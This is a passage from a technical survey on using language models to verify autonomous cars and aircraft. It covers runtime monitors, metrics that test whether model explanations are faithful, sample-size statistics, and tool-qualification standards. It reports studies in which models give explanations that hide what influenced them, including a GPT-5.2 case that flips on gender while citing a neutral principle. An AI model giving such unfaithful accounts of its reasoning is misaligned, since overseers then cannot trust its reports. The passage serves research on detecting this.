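In AIVV, the language models can overrule the detector and change it. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes the opposite arrangement for autonomous systems. The proposal builds on runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor checks a running system's behaviour against a formal rule. The monitor doesn't need a complete model of the system because it only checks what actually happens.

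The monitor would still decide whether the system had violated a rule, and the language model would support it by translating written requirements into formal rules. The model would also predict how the current situation is likely to continue, so that the monitor could warn of a violation in advance. *Watchdogs and Oracles* is a vision paper without experiments, so how well the combination would work is unknown.

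This arrangement would make the reason for a verdict much easier to check, since the monitor could point to the rule and the moment at which the system broke it. But the verdict is only as good as the translation. Take the requirement that a car must stop for a pedestrian on a crossing. A language model might write

G(pedestrian → F stop),

which means that whenever there is a pedestrian, the car stops at some later time. A monitor could never report a violation while the car was still driving, because a stop might yet come. With a limit of three seconds, the rule becomes

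G(pedestrian → F≤3 stop),

and the monitor can report a violation as soon as the time is up. Both formulas look reasonable, so Ferrando insists that someone validate whatever the language model produces.

Predictions carry a different risk, because they can make the monitor warn too late. In Ferrando's example, a language model trained on driving logs infers that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian is near a crossing. Most cars do, but the monitor is meant to detect the ones that don't, and the prediction could lower its estimate of the risk they pose.

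Ferrando proposes that the monitor discard unreliable predictions and go back to checking only what has already happened. This protects the verdict but loses the advance warning, and the system still needs a way to recognise unreliable predictions. Ferrando also acknowledges that language models may respond too slowly for driving or medical robotics, and suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance.

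## Which fidelity metrics can be trusted?

Fidelity metrics are hard to check. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that nobody usually knows a model's real reasons for a prediction, so there is no known correct score to compare a metric's result with.

Researchers can get around this by building cases in which they do know the reasons. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a measure for such cases called diagnosticity. If u is a more faithful explanation than v, the diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that F gives u the higher score:

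D(F) = P(F(u) > F(v)).

A metric that always ranks the pair correctly has a diagnosticity of 1, and flipping a coin gives 0.5.

### Models with known reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made the reason for a language model's answer known by changing what the model treats as true. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false fact that London is. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. For the first copy, a good metric should score "No, because Berlin is the capital" above "No, because London is the capital," since only the Berlin explanation is faithful to that copy.

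They built four sets of questions this way: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects in a category, and reasoning in several steps. They wrote the explanations themselves, since the models often failed to mention the altered fact. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and the seven metrics included four based on the edits by Lanham and colleagues. The other three work as follows:

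- CC-SHAP compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation.
- Simulatability is how much the explanation helps another model predict the answer.
- Counterfactual edits insert a word into the input. As *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes the rule, the explanation is unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the new word.

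Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen and then for Gemma. The CC-SHAP row is for explanations written before the answer.

| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
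| Paraphrase it | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |
| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

No metric was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Replacing the reasoning with filler ranked 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma, so an evaluator who validated this metric on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would have got most of the rankings backwards. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, scoring above chance (0.5) in all eight cases and significantly so in five. Even at its best, it ranked about two in five pairs wrongly.

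Some of the low scores may come from the test itself. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to each edited model than the other one. It nearly always was for facts, but less than half the time for analogies. If the model was still relying on the original fact, the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" were unreliable, so CC-SHAP's 0.32 and 0.94 on the analogies are hard to interpret. The multi-step task has only 200 questions, so a metric would need a score of about 0.57 to be distinguishable from chance, and the test could miss a weak but useful one.

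The two problems affect the fact-checking results less, but these results are still poor. Both models are small, but Zaman and Srivastava found no consistent improvement when they tried four of the metrics on versions of Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters.

### Scores near zero

Simulatability and counterfactual edits appear to perform far worse than guessing. That would be strange, because an evaluator could get an excellent metric by reversing one that reliably picked the wrong explanation.

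Most of this is due to the formula, which requires the faithful explanation to score strictly higher and so counts a tie as a failure. Simulatability will tie on almost every pair here, because "Berlin is the capital" and "London is the capital" both lead an observer to predict "no". Counterfactual edits will usually tie too, because inserting a random adjective will rarely change the answer. If ties counted as half a success, both metrics would probably score close to 0.5. They would still be useless for these pairs, but their scores would no longer be misleading.

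Ties also affect the paper's advice to prefer continuous scores over yes/no verdicts. For Qwen on analogies, the test that cuts the reasoning short scored 0.014 with yes/no verdicts and 0.501, which is chance, with continuous scores. The continuous version broke the ties without adding information about which explanation was faithful. The gain was real for filler on the fact-checking task, where the score rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

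A metric can also show a significant difference between two models but rank them in the wrong order, so a significant difference is not enough to validate it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared its metrics with an external criterion that had already established which of two models was more faithful. All of the metrics showed a significant difference, but one, based on blocking parts of the model's attention, ranked the less faithful model higher.

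### What a test has to observe

Some metrics can't work however much data the evaluator collects. Suppose one car stops at a crossing only when someone is on it, another always stops at crossings, and a third changes its plan whenever anything in the image changes. In scenes with a pedestrian, all three might stop and say they are stopping for the pedestrian, so collecting more of these scenes wouldn't help the evaluator tell them apart.

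An evaluator can identify a car that always stops by removing the pedestrian and checking whether the car still stops. Identifying a car that reacts to any change also requires an edit that shouldn't affect its behavior, such as repainting a parked van.

*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that an evaluator can run before testing any model. The evaluator lists the behaviours she wants to tell apart and works out what results each would produce in the planned test. If a faithful behaviour and an unfaithful one would produce the same results, the test can't measure faithfulness. Luo and colleagues applied this check to seven simple programs that answer logic questions. Only one of the programs updates its answers correctly under all conditions, but the seven were indistinguishable when tested only on unedited questions.

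Two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly. But they gave the right answer before and after a relevant edit, and kept their answer after an irrelevant one, only 32.4% of the time. The relevant edits replaced a fact and the irrelevant ones added one, so the models may have been reacting partly to that difference rather than to relevance. Still, accuracy on the original questions clearly overstated how well the models responded to changes.

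Reasoning-action consistency has the same weakness when an evaluator measures it from recordings. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore uses a stricter score, which requires a model's decision to match its stated intermediate steps both before and after someone changes them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies a similar idea inside the model. If the same concepts are active during the reasoning and the answer, that shows only that the two overlap, so the paper's test removes the shared concepts and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

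### Subtracting the noise floor

In their driving experiments, Manalu and colleagues used a paraphrase to measure the noise floor. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a baseline can change the conclusion.

Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions to which gender was irrelevant. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them, but it also changed its answer in 14.1% when they merely reworded a sentence. The difference of 0.8 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% is weak evidence of bias, and of unfaithfulness even if the model's explanations never mentioned gender. A larger model changed its answer in 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording. That difference of 1.4 points was statistically significant, but much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

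Suppose an evaluator runs a planted-cue test on a driving model. She adds "the passenger is late" to its instructions in 200 scenes. In 30 of them the planned manoeuvre changes and the explanation doesn't mention the passenger, so the usual rule would call 15% of the explanations unfaithful. She then rewords the original instructions without changing their meaning, and the manoeuvre changes in 24 of the same scenes. The corrected figure is

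30/200 − 24/200 = 15% − 12% = 3 percentage points.

Even the 3-point difference may be due to chance. Suppose 14 scenes changed under both edits, 16 only with the cue, and 10 only with the rewording. If the cue has no special effect, each of the 26 scenes that changed under only one edit is equally likely to have changed under either, and the cue would account for 16 or more of them about 16% of the time. The evaluator has no good evidence that the passenger's lateness influenced the car, so she can't fault the explanations for leaving it out.

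The planted cue and the paraphrase it is compared with should also change about the same amount of text. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. An evaluator who compares a long planted cue with a paraphrase that changes two words will underestimate the noise floor and find effects that aren't there.

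Repeating the test with different random seeds isn't a substitute for comparing edits with paraphrases. In a reanalysis of an earlier medical study, Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the random variation between runs. Twelve of those effects disappeared when paraphrases were the baseline. Only 5 of the reanalysis's 120 statistical tests found an effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

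A strict baseline could also hide real effects, so they checked for this. Swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male changed the two models' answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the baseline. Making the patient a year older instead hardly changed the answers. The method can therefore detect a strong effect and mostly avoids false positives. It may miss a moderate effect, because the reanalysis used only 100 cases and paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning raise the baseline.

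Counting changed answers can miss small but consistent effects. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B read biographies and guessed whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by roughly 40%, but changed the guess in only 0.7% more cases than rewording did. Similarly, an evaluator in a driving test would learn more from how much earlier the car brakes than from whether it stops.

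Yang and colleagues' experiments concern patients and biographies, not stated reasoning. They give a reason to recheck any study that had no such baseline, but they don't show how much of the unfaithfulness in earlier planted-cue studies was noise.

### Does the explanation help predict behaviour?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the idea that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do on related inputs.

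Mayne and colleagues reject older metrics partly because planted cues no longer change newer models' answers, which leaves the tests with nothing to measure. They call this the vanishing signal problem, and quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". But Young still found thousands of usable cases in open-weight models in 2026.

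They also criticise how other tests change the input. Inserting random words can produce nonsense, and altering one factor at a time doesn't show how a model combines several. An input that differs too much from the original tests general knowledge instead of the explanation. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a banknote, an observer would need to know what it believes about banknotes.

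Mayne and colleagues therefore took real cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of them, the related case differs from the original in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. A second language model, the predictor, sees the original case, the first model's answer and the related case, and predicts the answer to the related case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

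NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, so

NSG = (0.814 − 0.740) / (1 − 0.740) ≈ 28%.

A negative NSG would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five predictors. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

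| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

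Explanations helped for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, with Gemma 3 4B scoring highest. The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, capability had no clear link to score.

Unlike the simulatability test that scored near zero, NSG can separate the two copies of the model that disagree about the capital of France. If the related question is "Is London the capital of France?", the explanation about Berlin leads an observer to predict "no", and the one about London leads her to predict "yes". Only one of these predictions is right for each copy. Nobody has yet reported a diagnosticity score for NSG, and measuring one would be useful.

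Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column "highly misleading". In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve. But a case counts as highly misleading if all the predictors were wrong with the explanation, even if they were also all wrong without it, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

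### What affects the score

A model that gives different answers to the same question is hard to predict even if its explanations are perfect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should take this variation into account instead of relying on single runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate how much it limits NSG. A predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual scores were almost the same, 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen's was 46% of its limit and Gemma's was 38%.

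The predictor also affects the score. Explanations closed about 34% of the gap when Qwen3-32B was the predictor, but only about 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, which was already better at predicting without them. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same predictors.

Averages can also hide subjects on which explanations do harm. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7% overall but −30.4% on moral dilemmas, where an engineer would be better off ignoring its explanations. Similarly, a good average over ordinary driving wouldn't justify trusting a car's explanations at roadworks.

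### Prediction without the cause

An explanation can help with prediction even if it doesn't describe the cause. Suppose a car always writes "stop for the pedestrian" at crossings, but it actually stops because it detects the brake lights of the vehicle in front. Other drivers usually brake for pedestrians too, so an observer who relies on the explanation will usually predict correctly. She'll discover the error only in a scene with a pedestrian and no vehicle in front.

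Any sensible-sounding text might also help the predictor by giving it more context. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Predictions were better with the model's own explanations in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

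The result answers part of the objection, because generic explanations would have worked equally well whichever model wrote them. But the advantage is small. With explanations from other models, NSG was still between 28.0% and 33.2%, roughly 90% of what the models achieved by explaining themselves. Most of the gain therefore requires no access to the model's own reasons. Some of it may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it.

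A more direct reply is that the metric isn't meant to measure causes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model decides, from causal faithfulness, which corresponds to causal dependence. In a LessWrong summary, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say they study explanatory faithfulness. They expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so explanations will less often cause the answer, but they argue that the accuracy of explanations will still matter.

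This is a good reason not to demand causal dependence, but it doesn't solve the problem in the brake-light example. The car's explanation names the wrong reason, so it is wrong in the explanatory sense too, yet it could still earn a high NSG. The remedy is to choose related inputs that separate the stated reason from whatever usually accompanies it. Real data may contain few such inputs, so an evaluator would probably have to construct some, despite Mayne and colleagues' reservations about artificial ones.

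An explanation that correctly predicts a system's behavior is enough for some purposes, even if it doesn't identify the cause. A safety engineer can use one to find out whether a car will stop at the next hundred crossings, but needs to know the cause to repair the car.

### What small samples allow

Even a valid metric gives an uncertain result if it rests on few cases. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain. If x of n cases have some property and p = x/n, Wilson's formula gives the limits as

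(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The annotators for *Drive the Thoughts* found mismatches in 26 of 100 pairs, with an interval of 18% to 35%. A study of thousands of similar pairs could therefore find a rate of 20% or 33% without contradicting this result. Seven of the nine unsafe trajectories in the same set (78%) were mismatches, but the interval is 45% to 94%, so mismatches could make up anywhere from slightly less than half to nearly all of unsafe trajectories.

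Small samples can still help answer some questions. Of the 26 mismatched trajectories, 7 were unsafe (interval 14% to 46%), compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (1% to 9%). The intervals don't overlap, so the association between mismatch and unsafe behavior is unlikely to be chance, though its size is very uncertain. The data are less useful for evaluating monitors. The best one caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, but its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 91%.

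A researcher would need roughly 300 pairs to narrow the interval for a rate of 26% to about 5 percentage points either side, and about 1,200 to narrow it to about 2.5 points.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which isn't true of the three runs per clip in the study by Mayumu and colleagues. For their 94 missed pedestrians in 282 runs, it gives an interval of 28% to 39%. If all three runs on a clip always gave the same result, the 282 runs would amount to only about 94 independent cases, and the interval would be 25% to 43%. The correct interval is probably between these two. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by resampling whole groups of related questions when they calculated their intervals.

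### Checking the labels

None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels. Suppose one person labels 100 pairs of explanations and trajectories, and a second person checks 10 of them and agrees every time. By Wilson's formula, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 72%. At that rate, the second person would dispute about 28 of the 100 labels, which is more than the number of mismatches in the set.

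The check is even weaker for mismatches, the labels that matter most. If 26 of the 100 pairs are mismatches, a random sample of 10 will usually contain two or three. Agreement on so few is weak evidence that the annotators share a standard for what counts as a contradiction, even if they agree on every obvious match. If time is limited, it would be better for the second annotator to label all the mismatches and an equal number of matches, without seeing the original labels.

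In the study by Luo and colleagues, two reviewers each labelled all 96 edited items in a different random order, without seeing the expected answers or the models' output. They agreed on every item, so the lower confidence limit on their agreement rate is 96%. But the study's questions followed strict logical rules. Reviewers could disagree much more easily about whether a car that drifts half a metre to the left has carried out a "nudge".

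Wrong labels also limit a perfect monitor's score. Suppose that 4 of the 26 pairs labelled as mismatches actually match, and that one real mismatch is labelled as a match. A perfect monitor would flag all 23 real mismatches, 22 of which are labelled correctly. The five labelling errors would reduce its precision to 22/23 and its recall to 22/26, for an F1 of 0.90.

### Correcting for the judge

When a language model is the judge, the evaluator also has to allow for its mistakes. If a judge catches a share r of real mismatches and wrongly flags a share f of matching pairs, and the true rate of mismatches is m, then it will flag

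q = r × m + f × (1 − m).

In *Drive the Thoughts*, the small judge with lane data caught 23 of 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of 74 matching pairs, giving a detection rate r of 0.88 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.22. On a fleet of cars with a true mismatch rate of 5%, it would flag about 25% of pairs. Opus 5.5, with r = 0.81 and f = 0.05, would flag about 9% on the same fleet. Someone comparing the two results could mistake this difference between judges for a difference between fleets.

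The evaluator can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

m = (q − f) / (r − f).

This correction brings both judges' estimates back to about 5%. It works only if r and f are accurate and stay the same on the new data, but both come from 100 pairs that researchers chose for variety. When the true rate is as low as 5%, a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. For example, if the small judge's false-alarm rate on the new scenes were 0.20 instead of 0.22, the same share of flags would mean a true rate closer to 7%, but the corrected figure would still be about 5%. The evaluator could re-estimate both r and f by having people label a random sample of the new pairs.

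### What each kind of metric can do

| Kind of metric | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Reliable labels for the scene | Invented objects and omitted ones | Whether an object influenced the action |
| Reasoning-action consistency | The trajectory, road data, and a rule or judge | Announced manoeuvres that the car doesn't plan or carry out | Text and action that agree only because both depend on the images |
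| Planted cue | A cue that changes the output, and a paraphrase of equal size | Influences that the text leaves out | Everything, if the model ignores the cue |
| Editing the reasoning | Control over the model's text, and a paraphrase of equal size | Whether the action depends on the text | Influences that never appear in the text |
| Editing the scene | Realistic edits, some relevant and some not | Whether the action responds to the stated object | Whether the text had any part in the action |
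| Overlap of internal concepts | Access to the model's internal values | Concepts active in both the reasoning and the answer | Whether the answer depends on them, unless someone removes them |
| Prediction gain (NSG) | Related inputs, repeated runs and several predictors | Whether the explanation helps an observer anticipate behaviour | A stated reason that merely accompanies the real one |
| Comparison with an oracle | A formal model, a log or a known fault | False claims about another system | Claims the oracle doesn't cover, and how the tool reached its verdict |

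## What do existing rules require of a verification tool?

Engineers who build cars and aircraft already use software to check other software. Their safety standards set out when they must show that such a tool works, a process called tool qualification. The amount of evidence required depends on whether a mistake by the tool could let a fault through, and whether anyone would notice the mistake. A program that formats test reports needs little or no evidence, but one that decides whether a car passed its braking tests may need a lot, because a wrong pass could leave a faulty car on the road.

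For cars, the rules on tools are in part 8 of ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. The aviation equivalent is DO-330. Suppose a company wants to use the same language model under both standards, to check a car and an aircraft that taxis to the runway by itself. The model reads the logs and video from test runs and reports, with its reasons, whether the vehicle stopped for every pedestrian in its path.

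### The tool under ISO 26262

Engineers classify a tool separately for each use, starting with its impact. According to Siemens, the rating is TI1 if there is an argument that the tool can't introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. They then rate their confidence that they would prevent or detect a tool malfunction as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (anything else). The two ratings determine the tool confidence level, or TCL. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that TCL1 is the highest confidence, and that only tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need formal qualification.

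| Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level | Formal qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | Not required |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | Not required |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Required |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Required |

The language model is TI2 because it could approve a drive in which the car failed to stop. Its rating for error detection depends largely on what the engineers do with its reports.

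Suppose the model reviews 1,000 drives, the car failed to stop in 100 of them, and the model misses 20 of these failures. Engineers who check only its alarms will discover false alarms but none of the 20 misses. If they also watch a random tenth of the drives it passed, they will find about two of the misses. This would hardly justify even medium confidence, so the tool would be rated TD3 and therefore TCL3. A separate program that compares the car's speed with the positions of pedestrians might catch most of the misses and justify TD2. If an engineer watches every drive in full, the tool could be rated TD1 and would then need no qualification, but it would save hardly any work.

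The company would be making a weak argument if it said that its engineers read the model's explanations and would notice a bad one. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, it will probably write that the road was clear, which agrees with its verdict and gives the engineers no reason to look at the video. In the experiment by Zhang, Guo and colleagues on robot policies, people couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts.

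ISO 26262 lets a company qualify a tool by showing that its developers followed a safety standard, evaluating their development process, pointing to successful past use, or validating the tool with tests. A company that buys access to a language model has little influence over how its developers work, so validation is probably the most realistic option. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes engineers who validated a formal verification tool by treating it as a black box and running it on a set of test cases. An evaluator could test a language model the same way without knowing its weights, though the result would cover only the kinds of drive in the test set.

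### The tool under DO-330

DO-330 accompanies DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. DO-178C assigns software to levels according to how severe the consequences of a failure would be, with Level A the most critical. A 2017 circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, accepts the December 2011 editions of both standards as a way to show compliance. The circular isn't mandatory, and companies can propose other means. Its equivalent from EASA, the European regulator, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches it as far as practicable.

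A tool's qualification level, or TQL, depends on the level of the airborne software and on what the company uses the tool for. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the company uses its results to justify reducing or dropping some other check or development step.
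- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the company doesn't use it to justify skipping anything else.

| Use of the tool | Software at level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If the language model's verdicts only replace an engineer's review of the taxiing tests, criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5, the least demanding level, even if the aircraft's software is at level A. If the company also cites the verdicts as a reason to skip a review of the source code, criterion 2 applies and the tool needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that the treatment is stricter because DO-178C relies on several successive checks to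 catch errors. A company that drops one of these checks is trusting the tool to find whatever that check would have found.

The required level would rise much further if the tool made repairs. In the underwater-vehicle experiment by Kwon and colleagues, one agent proposed new controller settings. If settings like these went into level A aircraft software without anyone verifying them, the tool would fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1.

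The two standards can therefore treat the same tool differently. A carmaker that rarely checks the model's verdicts would have to qualify it at TCL3, the lowest confidence level. An aircraft maker could qualify it at TQL-5, which has the lightest requirements, as long as it used the verdicts only for the review they replaced.

### Using another tool as the check

An aircraft maker can avoid having to qualify a tool if it verifies the tool's output independently. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an informational paper on aviation software, adds that this verification must confirm the activity that the tool automates or replaces. In the example, someone would have to confirm that the aircraft did stop for people, not only that the tool's report is complete and clearly written. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* notes that other tools can do some or all of this verification.

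If one tool checks another, the company also has to consider whether a single error could affect both. Pothon mentions separate development teams and dissimilar technical approaches as ways to avoid this. A second language model may have learned from much of the same text as the first and may overlook the same person in the same dark video. A program that calculates distances from the aircraft's position and the recorded position of the person works differently, so it is less likely to make the same mistake, unless it relies on the same faulty sensor as the language model.

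The concern also applies to a single tool that produces something and then checks it. Suppose a language model turns the requirement "stop for pedestrians" into a test and later judges the result. If the model doesn't count wheelchair users as pedestrians, it will leave them out of the test and then report that the aircraft passed.

### Stating what the tool does

To qualify a tool at TQL-5, the user writes a document called the Tool Operational Requirements, which states what the tool has to do. The user then tests whether the tool meets these requirements in the environment where it will run, and checks whether they cover everything the user wants to rely on the tool for. According to Pothon, none of this requires data from the tool's developer. A user could therefore attempt it even with a model whose developer publishes very little.

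The document has to cover only the functions the user needs. For the language model, it could require the tool to report every run in which the aircraft, in daylight and with at least one working camera, came within 10 metres of a person without stopping. This requirement is narrow, but an evaluator can test it.

TQL-4 is much harder to meet. It requires a description of all the tool's functions, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches the description. A general-purpose language model can do many things unrelated to verification, such as translating poetry, and nobody has a complete list of them. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, identifies this lack of a specification as a general obstacle to assuring AI systems, along with the limits of testing without one. A company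 could enclose the model in software that accepts only flight recordings and returns only a verdict. That would limit what users could do with the tool, but it wouldn't specify how the model reaches a verdict.

If the company can't assemble enough data for TQL-4, DO-330 allows it to qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep doing the check it had hoped to drop. It can then record how the tool performs in service. If that check never finds an error over a long period, the company can use this record to support an application for TQL-4. A language model may not remain in use long enough to build such a record. If the company replaces the model every few months, the old model's record is weak evidence about its successor.

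### Keeping the tool the same

Qualification applies to a particular use of a particular tool, so a supplier can't sell a language model that is already qualified for every aircraft. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) states that the user is fully responsible for qualification, although the supplier can help by providing test reports and descriptions of the tool's functions.

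The user also has to keep track of versions, because the FAA expects an analysis of the effects when someone changes a qualified tool or the environment it runs in. This is a burden even for conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software model checker, warns that each release that changes what the tool can do may have to be qualified again.

Companies that use a language model over the internet may not control when it changes. They can avoid this by downloading and storing an open-weight model. The instructions given to the model are also part of the tool. In *Drive the Thoughts*, different instructions may account for much of the small judge's improvement between the August and November versions. A company that rewords its instructions should probably treat the change like a new release.

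### Repeating a test

Engineers test a conventional tool on the assumption that if it passes once, it will pass again on the same input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this method fails for AI systems that choose their output partly at random, because they can respond differently to the same input.

Suppose the language model detects the failure in a particular recording 90% of the time. It has a 90% chance of passing one test on that recording, and its chance of passing five in a row is

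0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Five successful runs would therefore be weak evidence that the tool always detects the failure. An evaluator would need 29 runs before a tool with this weakness had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

The problem is less fundamental than *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* suggests, because engineers who run a model on their own computers can often fix the random seed. When Nguyen and colleagues fed Alpamayo's own text back to it unchanged, it produced exactly the same trajectories. A company that uses a remote service may not have this control.

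Repeatable output can still be wrong. A model with a fixed seed may miss the same pedestrian every time, or detect her only because of an irrelevant detail in the log. Experiments by Yang and colleagues showed that just rewording a sentence can change a model's answer. So an evaluator who fixes the seed should also vary the recordings and the wording of the logs in ways that shouldn't change the verdict.

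### Revisions and drafts

The current edition of ISO 26262 part 8 dates from 2018. A draft of its replacement went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The scope in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026) still includes confidence in software tools and doesn't mention AI. The testing company UL Solutions, in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), expected the new edition in 2027, with changes that would adapt part 6 to machine learning. But part 6 concerns the software in the vehicle, so those changes wouldn't necessarily affect a language model that checks that software.

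ISO/PAS 8800 is a separate specification for AI in road vehicles. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), it covers methods of verification, the evidence needed to argue that a system is safe, and "tools used to support AI". A tool that helps engineers build or test an AI system would fit that last description whether or not the tool itself uses AI. The summary doesn't mention explanations or AI used as a verifier.

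European aviation bodies are also working on rules for AI. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, and *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) cites that issue. EASA has since proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation, in NPA 2025-07. The standards body EUROCAE is developing ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* calls ED-324 the first dedicated aviation standard for governing AI. The proposed guidance and ED-324 both concern AI in aviation generally, and they may not settle how to qualify a language model as a verification tool.

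Adelard's report, completed in March 2026, comes closer to the subject, though it is advice to a regulator and not a rule. It describes the use of generative AI to write and test software as a particular concern for computer-based systems in the nuclear industry.

### The EU AI Act

Ferrando lists the EU AI Act, ISO 26262 and DO-178C among the rules that require structured evidence of safety, traceability and compliance, and argues that certifiers should also accept evidence collected while a system is running. An amending law moved the dates for the Act's duties on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

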